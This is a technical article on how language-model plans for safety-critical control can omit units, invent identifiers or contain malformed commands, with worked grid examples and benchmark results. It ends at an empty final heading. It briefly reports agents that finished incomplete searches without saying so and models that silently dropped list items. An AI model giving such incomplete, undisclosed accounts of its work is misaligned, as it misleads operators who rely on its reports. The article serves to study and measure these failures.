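# Missing units and invalid commands in plans written by language models for safety-critical control

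## What a structured plan is and how it can be wrong

A large language model is a program that takes a prompt and produces text that plausibly follows it, such as an answer, a piece of code or a set of orders for machines. Researchers have used such orders to direct whole groups at once. *Harnessing Language for Coordination* (2024) introduces HIVE, a system in which the player of a strategy game describes what they want in ordinary language. The model expands this into a plan for up to thousands of game units, with a target position and a behaviour for each.

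The same arrangement could run generators, valves, aircraft or robots, where a bad plan can injure people or wreck equipment. A *unit* is anything that must receive a command. The *registry* is the trusted list of all units that exist at the time of planning and that the plan must cover. A *structured plan* is machine-readable output that pairs units with commands, so software can carry it out without a person retyping anything. Such a plan can fail in ways that have little to do with strategy: it can leave out a unit, contain a command the receiving system cannot carry out, or name a unit that does not exist.

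### From tokens to commands

A model writes a plan one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, works through a small case in which the pick is always the most probable token. The probability of a whole text is then a product of these single steps, as *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. For a plan of m tokens that follows a prompt c:

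Pr(x₁, …, xₘ | c) = Pr(x₁ | c) × Pr(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × Pr(xₘ | c, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

Each factor concerns only the next token. The plan is still unfinished at every step, so no step compares the finished plan with the registry. For example, after the fifth entry in a list, a comma leads to a sixth entry and a closing bracket ends the list, so the choice of that one token can determine whether a sixth unit gets a command.

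Take a small power grid with six generators, G1 to G6. Each produces 80 MW, so 480 MW in all, and demand is rising to 540 MW. The right plan sets each generator to 90 MW. Suppose the model writes this instead:

```json
{"setpoints": [
  {"unit": "G1", "mw": 90},
  {"unit": "G2", "mw": 90},
  {"unit": "G3", "mw": 90},
  {"unit": "G5", "mw": 90},
  {"unit": "G6", "mw": 90},
  {"unit": "G7", "mw": 90}
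]}
```

G4 has no entry, and the grid has no G7.

The format is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), the usual choice for structured plans. Bray (2017) gives the standard definition in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*. An object is a collection of name/value pairs in curly brackets, and an array is an ordered list in square brackets. A parser turns the text into data that a program can use. Small mistakes make the text invalid. For example, a bracket may be missing, or a number may be written as 090 instead of 90, which JSON doesn't allow because of the extra zero at the start. Some parsers accept these mistakes anyway.

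Bray warns that receiving software will behave unpredictably if an object contains the same name twice, such as "G3": 90 and later "G3": 80. Many parsers keep only the last pair, others report an error, and some return both. This weakness of the format matters for control because a parser that keeps only the last pair removes the conflict before any later check can detect it.

A *schema* is a formal description of the fields, types and values that an output may contain. Most people write schemas for JSON in a language called JSON Schema. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) lists its rules keyword by keyword. A reasonable schema for the generator plan would require "setpoints" to be present (`required`) and to hold exactly six elements (`minItems`, `maxItems`), no two of them identical (`uniqueItems`). Each "unit" would have to be a string and each "mw" a number (`type`)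 between, say, 0 and 120 (`minimum`, `maximum`). The plan above satisfies all these rules.

The designer could also list the six permitted names with the keyword `enum`, which would reject G7. But `uniqueItems` would still accept two entries for G3, one at 90 MW and one at 80 MW, because they count as different elements. A six-entry list containing both must be missing another generator.

The other gap is that the names in the schema can go out of date. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), the current draft of the next version of the standard, requires validation keywords to accept or reject an input based only on the schema and the input itself. A validator therefore cannot look up which generators are currently online. Software can write a fresh schema from the registry before each plan and use it to block invalid tokens while the model writes, but any errors in the registry's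 list will carry over into the schema.

In the last step, ordinary code executes the plan. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the common pattern. The developer declares each function with a name and a schema for its arguments. The model returns a function name and arguments in JSON, and the application parses the arguments and runs the matching function. For a control system, the declared functions make up the *command vocabulary*, the fixed set of commands and arguments that the receiving system accepts. In the guide's sample code, an unknown function name raises an error.

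An omission raises no such error, because the code has nothing to reject if the model never writes a call for G4. A response may contain any number of calls, including none, and the setting that forces the model to act requires only one or more.

### Defining the faults

Let U be the registry and let the plan P be a list of n entries, each pairing an identifier with a command. Write ids(P) for the set of identifiers that appear in P. Four faults follow:

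- *Omissions* are the members of U − ids(P), the units in the registry for which the plan contains no command.
- *Invented identifiers* are the members of ids(P) − U, the names or numbers in the plan that match no unit in the registry.
- *Duplicates* are identifiers that appear in more than one entry. A set ignores repetition, so finding them means counting entries.
- *Malformed commands* are commands that software cannot parse, that lie outside the command vocabulary, or that have missing or wrongly typed arguments.

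In the example, U is {G1, G2, G3, G4, G5, G6} and ids(P) is {G1, G2, G3, G5, G6, G7}. The first difference is {G4} and the second is {G7}.

Simpler checks find nothing. The plan should have six entries and has six. The setpoints should add up to 540 MW and do. The reason the count fails as a test is easy to write down. Let o be the number of omissions, v the number of invented identifiers and d the number of surplus entries due to duplicates. Then

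n = |U| − o + v + d

and the count comes out right whenever o = v + d. Every omission that an invention or a duplicate offsets is invisible to it. The total has the same weakness, since it includes the 90 MW assigned to G7. Only 450 MW of the planned output belongs to generators that exist, and how much power the grid really gets depends on what G4 does without a command.

The example is contrived, but probably only slightly. A prompt that asks for six setpoints totalling 540 MW specifies only the count and the total, and a model can get both right while getting a name wrong.

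Malformed commands complicate the definition of an omission slightly. If the plan has an entry for G4 but sets it to "ninety", G4 is in ids(P), so the set difference does not flag it. G4 still has no usable command, just as if the model had skipped it. A check for units without usable commands should therefore discard malformed entries before comparing the sets.

### Six levels of correctness

A plan can pass or fail at several levels, and "valid" in a product description or a paper may refer to any of them.

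| Level | A generator plan that fails here |
| --- | --- |
| It parses | The final bracket is missing |
| It fits the schema | G2's setpoint is the word "ninety" |
| It names only real units | It has an entry for G7 |
| It covers all units | It has no entry for G4 |
| It is physically feasible | G2 must climb 10 MW in a minute and can manage 5 |
| It is safe | Every generator can comply, but the new flows overload a transmission line |

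A plan must parse before anyone can test anything else about it. Beyond that, passing one level guarantees little about the others. The plan with G7 in it parses and fits its schema but fails the next two levels. A plan that keeps all six generators at 80 MW names the right units, covers them all and gives no generator an impossible command, but it leaves the grid 60 MW short.

A model's output can match a schema and still be wrong. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested four openly available models on 300 synthetic restaurant requests, which the models had to turn into JSON orders from a seven-item menu. Each model was tested once with the schema only written in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, produced schema-valid output every time in both conditions, but its orders were fully correct in only 83.0% of cases without enforcement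 and 81.3% with it, a difference well within chance.

The weakest model, Gemma-2-2B, also produced 100% schema-valid output under enforcement, but it got only 2.0% of orders right. In 41.7% of cases it accepted an order that it should have refused or queried, such as a dish containing the customer's allergen. Enforcement did help Llama-3.1-8B, raising its schema validity from 68.7% to 100% and cutting its unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%.

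These percentages are weak evidence about power grids, because the models are small or mid-sized by 2026 standards, the menu is tiny, and Li's scoring is strict enough to count leaving out a default size as an error. The practice of scoring the levels separately should still carry over. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) also does this, and measures the gap between levels as the share of outputs that fit the schema but are wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) points out that enforcement during generation ensures the form of an output but not the correctness of its values. However, neither the restaurant orders nor these general benchmarks test coverage of a registry, which is the level where the generator plan went wrong.

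### A real prompt: COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a system that has to cover a registry. Goecks and Waytowich, two researchers at the US Army's research laboratory, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write military "courses of action" and tested them in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The friendly side has 16 units: nine armour, three mechanised infantry, two aviation, one mortar and one reconnaissance. They must cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and take an objective on the far side.

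The prompt gives the model the mission, the terrain and a JSON list of every unit on both sides, with its number, type and position. The model returns a JSON plan in which each friendly unit has a record with a command in it. The vocabulary has two commands:

- `attack_move_unit(unit_id, target_x, target_y)` sends a unit to a point on the map, fighting whatever it meets on the way.
- `engage_target_unit(unit_id, target_unit_id, target_x, target_y)` sends a unit against a particular enemy at a given position.

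The enemy has 17 units, so U contains 16 of the 33 unit numbers in the prompt. A record that gives orders to an enemy unit would count as an invented identifier here, even though its number appears in the prompt, because the registry contains only the units the plan may command.

The researchers repeatedly instruct the model to give every friendly unit a command. In the system prompt, printed in an appendix, they write that a course of action is complete only if every friendly unit has a command, and later that it is "of vital importance that all friendly units are given commands". They repeat this in the output template, where "every single one of them" stands in place of the remaining records. Each unit follows its opening command until the battle ends or a new plan arrives, so a unit that the model skips at the start may never receive one.

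The same template contains two worked records, and both appear to be faulty by the prompt's own rules. The first, for an infantry unit numbered 4295229441, uses the command `move_unit`, which is not in the vocabulary. The second belongs to an aviation unit numbered 4299948033 and reads:

`engage_target_unit(4295229441, 3355229433)`

The first argument should be the number of the unit receiving the order. Here it is the infantry unit's number from the record above. The command also has two arguments instead of the four in its definition, because the target's coordinates are missing.

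These may be slips in an illustration that nobody meant to run, but they are a useful test of the definitions because whether the template omits a unit depends on where a check reads the identifiers. If the check reads the "unit_id" fields, ids(P) contains both units and coverage looks fine, but if it reads the identifiers inside the commands, ids(P) contains the infantry unit twice and omits the aviation unit. A completeness check has to read whichever field the receiving system acts on.

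A schema would catch only some of this. Its `pattern` keyword can require that the command string begin with a permitted name and have the right number of arguments, which would reject both records as they stand. A schema alone could not catch the mismatched number, because that means comparing the number in the command with the number in the record. Dusseault and colleagues explain that JSON Schema is designed so that a validator can work without consulting data elsewhere in the same document.

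The published results don't show whether GPT-4 Turbo copied the faults or left units out despite the three reminders. Goecks and Waytowich report the total game score and the casualties on each side. The text-only version had a higher average score than all the earlier reinforcement-learning systems, even without human feedback. They don't report how often plans were incomplete or commands were malformed, although they generated only five plans, or 80 commands, for each version of the system.

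The score is a poor substitute because a plan could score respectably with a unit or two missing. The score awards 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and for each enemy destroyed, and deducts 10 for each friendly unit lost or retreating over a bridge it had crossed. A unit left on the west bank without orders would miss the 10 points for crossing, but it might well survive and avoid the deduction. COA-GPT's friendly casualties were higher than those of the earlier systems, which Goecks and Waytowich tentatively attribute to giving each unit a single command at the start instead of controlling it continuously. Faulty commands could in principle have contributed, but casualty totals alone would not show whether they did.

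COA-GPT draws the proposed movements on a map, and a commander approves or amends them before the plan is carried out. A missing unit would therefore be caught if somebody noticed that one of sixteen arrows was missing. The project has since been used outside the game. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes its use in a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. In that article, the programme's manager says researchers can easily swap the system's components, so the 2024 prompt may no longer be part of it.

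## Why models leave units out

The COA-GPT prompt told GPT-4 Turbo three times to give every friendly unit a command, so its designers evidently thought the model might leave one out. The model can end the list too soon, reach the output limit before finishing, or replace the last entries with a phrase such as "and so on". It also keeps no explicit record of the units it has covered, and each extra unit adds a requirement that may make the others harder to meet. Experiments support some of these explanations fairly directly, while others are little more than plausible.

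### The list ends too soon

A model ends its output with a stop token, which tells the software to stop generating text. In a JSON plan, the model leaves units out slightly earlier, when it closes the list with a bracket too soon. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the earlier product of single-step probabilities to whole entries and adds one factor, Pr(stop | c, e₁, …, eₖ), the probability that the model stops after k entries, given the prompt c. Training should bring this probability close to zero while units are still missing, but nothing forces it to be zero.

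The main experiment used 240 lists of 15 words, each with a simple rule such as "contains a double letter". The model had to either list every word that satisfied the rule or answer yes or no for one word at a time. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of correct items that the model included) and precision (the share of included items that were correct). F1 reaches 1 only if the model includes every correct item and nothing else. Listing went much worse than judging. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, scored 0.475 when listing and 0.761 when judging.

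Replacing the free list with a JSON form that had a field for every word raised F1 from 0.396 to 0.528 for the same model, and by less for two smaller ones. With the form, the model no longer had to copy out a selection of words or choose when to stop. Copying and stopping therefore explain part of the gap, though the experiment can't separate their effects. Every unit belongs in a plan, but only some of the words belonged on the list, so a model could also have stopped because it had wrongly ruled out the rest.

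*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) describes a direct way to prevent early stops. The software sets the stop token's score to minus infinity, so the model can't choose it until the text reaches its last section. It does the same to closing pleasantries such as "I hope these...". For a JSON plan, the software would also have to block the closing bracket.

The output limit is a simpler cause. Every request has a maximum number of output tokens, and the text stops when it reaches that limit. If each generator's entry takes 15 tokens, a limit of 4,000 tokens cuts the plan off after about 266 generators. A strict parser then rejects the plan because its closing brackets are missing. A lenient parser that adds the missing brackets is more dangerous, because it turns the cut-off plan into a valid list that leaves out the remaining generators.

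Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, which can count towards the same output limit and make it easier to hit. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), a test by a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, found an extreme case. When asked to write a report containing more than 5,000 given words, Gemini 3.1 Pro began to use its entire output limit on reasoning and produced little or no report.

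Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, probably ran into the output limit too. They capped outputs at 20,000 tokens and asked models to process up to 2,000 items at once. At 2,000 items, parsing errors rose to nearly 30%. The cap left only ten tokens per item, including any reasoning, so truncation likely caused some of these errors.

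Older models already had trouble with long outputs. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) surveys the earlier tests. In one, Qwen2-72B, a model from 2024, wrote 94.3% of the prescribed parts of a 16,000-token text but only 66.2% when the target was 32,000 tokens. Early stopping, truncation or both could explain the drop.

A model can also write a placeholder for the missing entries. People often abbreviate lists with "and so on", and models trained on their text may do the same, but this is conjecture. COA-GPT's output template abbreviated its list in this way. A bare "..." is invalid JSON, so a parser will reject it. An entry such as `{"unit": "all others", "mw": 90}` is worse, because it is valid JSON and fits any schema that requires only a string and a number. Under the definitions above, it counts as one invented identifier and many omissions, although a human reader would understand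 it.

In a related failure, models sometimes complete part of a list and then stop. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados ran 4,620 trials in which twelve of the cheaper models had to give an answer for each item. In 171 of them, the model answered for the first few items and left out the rest. Only 27 of those responses included a suggestion to split the list into batches, and 19 of the 27 came from GPT-5 Nano. Most of the other models gave no warning. In Arize's test, GPT 5.5 sometimes began a report and then broke off with a message that it could not fit 4,000 terms into one response. A person reading the response could act on that message, but software that extracts only the JSON would discard it.

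### No running tally

In principle, a model can work out which units are left by looking back at what it has written, but no part of the generation procedure keeps a tally. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, argue that without a predefined skeleton a model has no principled way to tell whether its list is complete, even with unlimited output. Their experiments bear on this claim but don't test it in isolation.

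The EVE method (Extraction, Validation and Enumeration) was applied to a form of hazard analysis in which engineers list every control action that could make a system unsafe. The models had to find all the control components, such as sensors and actuators, in descriptions from a set of 100 patents. A single query found 65.6% of them on average. Merging the answers to two, three and four differently worded queries raised this to 87.8%, 90.7% and 92.1%. Precision fell from 57.3% to 16.9% as queries were added, because the merged list kept every wrong answer and every alternative name for the same part.

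In Chen and Fleming's theory, omissions shrink exponentially with the number of queries, and their own figures allow a rough test. If every query missed each component independently with a probability of 34.4%, two queries would find 88.2% of the components, three 95.9% and four 98.6%. The actual result for two queries is very close to this, but the results for three and four fall well short, which suggests that some components are hard to find regardless of the number of queries.

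The last step of the analysis combines the components into unsafe scenarios. Strikingly, all four models produced only about four scenarios per patent when they listed them freely, even though the prompt asked for all of them. When ordinary code looped through the combinations and the model only filled in the details, the models' averages ranged from 78 to 220. These figures don't show how many scenarios were right, and a loop over all combinations is bound to produce many.

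The best evidence that models fail to keep a tally comes from switching reasoning on. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports that on the 15-word lists, GPT-5.1's F1 for listing rose from 0.673 to 0.976 with a low reasoning setting, almost matching its score for judging words one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 0.881 to 0.964. Chen, Chen and colleagues think the hidden working lets the model apply the rule to each word in turn before it writes the list. Small models also reached F1 scores between 0.978 and 0.999 when they wrote the rule as a short Python function for the computer to apply. The gains from reasoning are what one would expect if models were losing track of the words, but they don't prove it, because reasoning changes many things at once.

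The same weakness appears on a much larger scale when agents search document collections. An agent is a model that can run code and open files by itself. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, gave agents ten tasks, each of which was to find every document in a collection that met some condition:

- *Fact-checking:* claims that the accompanying evidence contradicts or does not support, in three collections.
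- *Programming:* submitted solutions that a judging system had rejected.
- *Law:* court decisions paired with a wrong account of a precedent, passages citing particular cases, and contract clauses of a given type.
- *Medicine:* trials in which a treatment lowered some outcome, clinical texts containing an error, and papers reporting particular drug reactions.

The collections held between 4,676 and 290,956 documents, of which roughly 4% to 8% were relevant. Each agent made 100 runs, on ten random halves of each collection. Two of the agents ran in OpenAI's Codex and one in Anthropic's Claude Code, all with very high reasoning settings. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that passed every document to GPT-6-Luna, a weaker model.

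| System | Recall | Precision | Tokens used, as a multiple of the collection's length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol in Codex | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6-Astra in Codex | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 |
| Program using GPT-6-Luna | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 |

Opus 5.5 had the best F1, at 64.4%. On samples of 100 documents per task, the same three agents scored between 92.9% and 94.0%, so they could usually recognise a relevant document when they saw one. Half the documents in those samples were relevant, which makes high precision easier and exaggerates the difference somewhat, so recall gives a cleaner comparison. As the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to full size, the two Codex agents' recall fell from 80.0% and 84.3% to 48.4% and 53.1%, while Opus 5.5's fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%.

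The Codex agents mostly wrote search rules and never opened most of the documents. In one run on the largest collection, 287,809 of the 290,956 documents never appeared in GPT-6.1-Sol's context. Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among smaller models, which read them in batches. The simple program nearly matched Opus 5.5's recall at less than a tenth of the cost. It went through the documents with a loop in ordinary code, so it could not lose its place.

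The agents also differed in how often they reported gaps. In 184 of 200 Codex runs, the final message did not mention that the search was incomplete. In 72 of 100 Opus 5.5 runs, the agent reported that its results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned only some limitation.

None of these percentages measures how often plans omit units. Searching a large corpus is harder than covering a supplied list, because the agent has to open each document and judge whether it belongs. A planner's prompt names every unit, and all of them belong in the plan.

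### Many requirements at once

A plan for 16 units must meet 16 requirements in a single output. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) presents IFScale, the best-known test of how models perform as the number of requirements grows. In the test, 20 models had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given keywords. With 500 keywords, the best model included only 68%.

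Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to 150 keywords or more and then began to decline. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped quickly before levelling off at a low score. As the number of keywords grew, a larger share of the errors were omissions rather than variants such as "accountable" for "accountability". For Llama 4 Scout, omissions outnumbered variants by almost 35 to 1 at 500 keywords. Short outputs may explain some of the omissions. At 500 keywords, o3's reports were only about 1,500 tokens long, so about every third word would have had to be a keyword.

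These numbers are out of date. Arize repeated the test in May 2026, first on three of the original models and then on newer ones. The original models roughly matched their old results. The newer models included all 500 keywords, so Arize extended the test to thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro started dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half by 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT 5.5 held 99% accuracy up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Fitting unrelated words into a coherent report is also an odd task, and probably harder than filling in the same short record repeatedly.

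It is less clear why extra requirements hurt. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested up to ten instructions and found that conflict between them is an important factor. Commands to different generators seldom contradict each other, although they can compete for a shared total such as the 540 MW in the earlier example, so conflict seems unlikely to be the main reason for a missing unit.

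Kutomanov's own experiment largely removed conflict between rules, but there was still a limit to how many the model could follow. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had to copy out meaningless text and replace certain words according to a list of independent rules. It could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados report that the number of items matters more than the length of the text. Padding the items with irrelevant sentences more than doubled the average length but barely changed success rates. Success meant getting a final total right, so the results mix omissions with errors of classification and counting.

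One proposed mechanism is that the model's attention, its weighing of earlier text when it predicts the next token, spreads too thinly over many items. Kutomanov cites an experiment on small models trained for a memory task, in which attention spread out as the task required them to remember further back. The idea that this explains missing entries in a large model's output is still a guess.

### How small omission rates add up

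Suppose the model drops each unit independently with probability p. A plan for N units is then complete with probability

(1 − p)^N

If a model omits each unit independently with probability p = 0.1%, the chance that a plan includes every unit is 98.4% for 16 units and 36.8% for 1,000. A controller that receives a new 16-unit plan every five minutes would get about 4.6 incomplete plans a day out of 288. Limiting this to one incomplete plan a year would require p to be about one in 1.7 million. An accuracy of 95% per unit may sound respectable in a benchmark, but a 16-unit plan would then be complete only 44% of the time.

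The formula assumes that p stays the same as the plan grows and that omissions are independent of one another. Both assumptions seem doubtful. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) provides data for testing the first. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, and Eliav counted the essays that followed every rule. If p were constant, we could predict the share of a model's essays that follow all 40 or 80 rules by raising its share with 10 rules to the fourth or eighth power.

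| Model | Fully correct, 10 rules | Predicted, 40 rules | Measured, 40 rules | Predicted, 80 rules | Measured, 80 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 77.4% | 23.8% | 59.9% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 71.3% | 31.2% | 50.9% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 52.2% | 11.9% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 27.6% | 10.0% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

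The formula works reasonably well for Qwen 27B and badly for the models that did best with 10 rules. The mismatch is probably larger than it looks, because the hardest rules made up half of the 10-rule set and a small part of the longer sets. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gives an extreme case. When a limit on characters per line was the only instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept within it 99% and 97% of the time, respectively. With five other instructions added, those rates fell to 20% and 2%.

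A plan's entries are more alike than these rules, so a test with many similar steps may be a better guide. In *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025), models received a written description of a maze with locked doors and had to return the exact sequence of actions for getting through it. Success fell roughly as exp(−L/L₀), where L is the number of actions and L₀ is a constant for each model. This has the same form as (1 − p)^L, where p is the error rate per action. The highest L₀, 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, corresponds to an error rate of about 1.2%. Llama 4 Maverick, which the paper examined more closely, gave mostly correct actions but left out more and more of the necessary ones as the path grew.

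Ramezanali and colleagues also found that the first error tended to come earlier in longer mazes. A model was substantially more likely to go wrong at step 5 of an 80-step path than at step 5 of a 20-step path, which a constant error rate per step, p, can't produce. The overall curve can still look as if p were constant if later steps are safer, because it depends only on the combined risk along the path. Maze steps depend on each other in a way that commands to separate generators mostly don't, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Its direction is still a reason not to test a planner on 20 units and extrapolate to 1,000.

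The tests by Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados come closest to a real plan, because the models had the whole list in the prompt and had to return an answer for each item. Nearly all of the 171 runs with omissions involved 500 items or more. The design included 1,260 runs of that size, so roughly one in seven left items out. The 3,360 runs with 200 items or fewer had almost no omissions. These results suggest that a model is much less likely to leave units out of a plan with 16 units than out of one with 1,000.

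The rates may well be different in a real plan. The study left its more expensive models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, out of this part, and they might do better. But the answers were keyed 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gave the models a running count. An identifier such as 4299948033 doesn't indicate which unit comes next.

Those runs are also evidence against assuming that omissions are independent, since a model that answers only the first few items drops hundreds at once. Plans with the same average omission rate can therefore fail in very different ways. If plans for 1,000 units omit an average of one unit each and omissions are independent, about 63% of plans are incomplete, and most of those lack only one or two units. If every failure instead cuts off the last 500 units, the same average means that only 0.2% of plans are incomplete, but each of those leaves half the system without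 commands.

A model can get a perfect benchmark score and still produce many incomplete plans. Suppose it includes every word in five runs of 500 words each, which is how many runs Arize used for the older models. If omissions are independent, those 2,500 words show with 95% confidence only that p, the chance of omitting a given word, is below about 0.12%. At that rate, 70% of plans for 1,000 units would be incomplete. To show with the same confidence that a controller that plans every five minutes will produce no more than one incomplete plan a year, a tester would need about 315,000 complete plans in a row, or three years of operation.

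### Position in the prompt

Studies seem to disagree about whether an item's position in the prompt matters. Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared error rates in the first and last thirds of a keyword list. The rates were about equal for short lists. At around 150 to 200 keywords, the error rate was noticeably higher in the last third, and beyond 300 the difference shrank again as models made errors throughout the list. Earlier studies in Kutomanov's survey also disagree about whether models handle early or late items better. When models had to include between 3 and 20 given words, GPT-4 favoured words early in the list and LLaMA3-8b favoured late ones. When models had to find a fact in a long text, they did best if it was near the beginning or the end.

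In other experiments, order had almost no effect. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados shuffled their items twice and got nearly the same success rates. Reordering the 15 words in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* lowered F1 by an average of 0.02, which is within the margin of error. Shuffling the facts in seqBench also made little difference, unless the description contained many irrelevant facts.

Much of this conflict may arise because shuffling can miss even a strong bias against late items. If a model always drops the last item on a list, shuffling changes which item it drops, but the score stays the same. Finding such a bias requires comparing error rates by position, as Jaroslawicz and colleagues did.

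The location of the whole list can also affect compliance, but the effect differs by model. Eliav put 160 rules either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message. Moving them to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

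With a position bias, omissions would not be independent from one plan to the next. If p is 0.1% and omissions are independent, the chance that the model omits a particular unit from two given consecutive plans is one in a million. But software will often list the registry in the same order in every prompt. If the model tends to drop whatever comes last, the same generator could go without a command for hours. Shuffling the registry before each plan would spread that risk across the units but would not reduce the number of omissions.

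## Malformed commands and invented identifiers

A generator can lack a usable command even when the plan contains an entry meant for it. The entry may be unreadable, or it may give the right command but name the wrong generator or one that doesn't exist. These faults have different causes, and no single check finds them all.

### Seven faults

Suppose the six-generator grid accepts one command, `set_output(unit, mw)`. A plan can then go wrong in at least seven ways:

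| Fault | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Broken syntax | `set_output(G2, 90` has no closing bracket |
| Unknown command | `boost(G2, 90)` is not in the vocabulary |
| Missing or wrongly typed argument | `set_output(G2)`, or `set_output(G2, "ninety")` |
| Real command for the wrong unit | `set_output(G3, 120)`, when G2 is the generator that should go to 120 MW |
| Outdated identifier | `set_output(G4, 90)`, an hour after operators disconnected G4 |
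| Invented identifier | `set_output(G7, 90)`, on a grid that has never had a G7 |
| Duplicate or contradictory commands | `set_output(G3, 90)` and later `set_output(G3, 80)` |

The first three rows list malformed commands. An outdated identifier is also an invented one under the earlier definition, but it has its own row because it comes from old data and because the disconnected generator's controller may still accept commands.

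A real command for the wrong unit is the hardest error to detect. If the model swaps the setpoints of G2 and G3, the plan still parses, fits its schema and names all six generators exactly once, and the setpoints add up to the correct total.

*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), which tests whether agents can recover from faulty tool calls, uses a narrower classification with four error types: the wrong tool, an empty parameter, a wrong parameter name and a wrong parameter value. All four concern a single call, so they leave out duplicates and contradictions, which software can find only by comparing entries.

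One faulty command can contain several kinds of error. *EDGEGEN* (2026) shows a test task for a flight-booking assistant, generated by an automatic method called TaskBench, with the argument `user_id='user_id U55201'`. The database has no user U55201, and the value wrongly includes the argument's name. A schema that requires only a string would accept it.

Designers cause some malformed commands by not specifying a tool's arguments in the prompt. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The prompt listed the tools but not their arguments, and showed the call format with the placeholder `{"param": "value"}`. Models wrote `duration` instead of `duration_minutes`, or copied the word `param` into their calls.

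### Valid JSON with wrong values

Li's restaurant orders showed that output can fit a schema and still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* measures this problem in 21 models, using three kinds of source: 5,000 sets of text passages, 209 documents converted from PDF, and 115 meeting transcripts. Each model received a question, a schema and the source as text, and had to answer in JSON.

On the text passages, GPT-5.4's answers fit the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of the individual values matched the reference answer, and only 48.6% of the answers were entirely correct. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of the values right on text, 67.2% on documents and 23.7% on meetings. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35", an error that no schema check would find.

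The strict scoring marks "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American", and it compares lists position by position, so a correct item in the wrong place counts as an error. The researchers also turned reasoning off where they could and to its lowest setting elsewhere, which probably made some models less accurate.

Scoring by position may be harsh for a benchmark, but some control formats do depend on position. Suppose a plan gives six setpoints without names, as `[90, 85, 95, 90, 80, 100]`, and the receiving system assigns them to G1 to G6 in order. If the model skips the 85, G2 to G5 each receive the setpoint meant for the next generator, and G6 receives nothing. Writing each generator's name beside its setpoint avoids this.

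*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) separates missing information from wrong information. A *missing key* is a field that the model leaves out. A *missing value* is a field that is absent or empty, and a *wrong value* is one that differs from the reference. The paper also subdivides wrong values, so that the text "42" in place of the number 42 counts as a milder error than a different number. It tests 22 open models, plus GPT-4o for comparison, on 995 synthetic office emails, such as requests for sick leave or reminders about borrowed equipment.

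Missing keys were mainly a problem for the smallest models. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, they appeared in 36.8% of the faulty outputs from the 1.5-billion-parameter version and in 1.2% or less of those from the larger versions. But even the 70-billion-parameter version got at least one value wrong in about half of the tests.

Enforcing the schema changed the kind of error more than the number of correct outputs. Across all models, outputs that software couldn't use at all fell from 1,597 to 18, but fully correct outputs also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. This is only a partial improvement for a control system, because a parser would have rejected the unusable outputs but accepts correctly formatted ones with wrong values.

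### Copying a table

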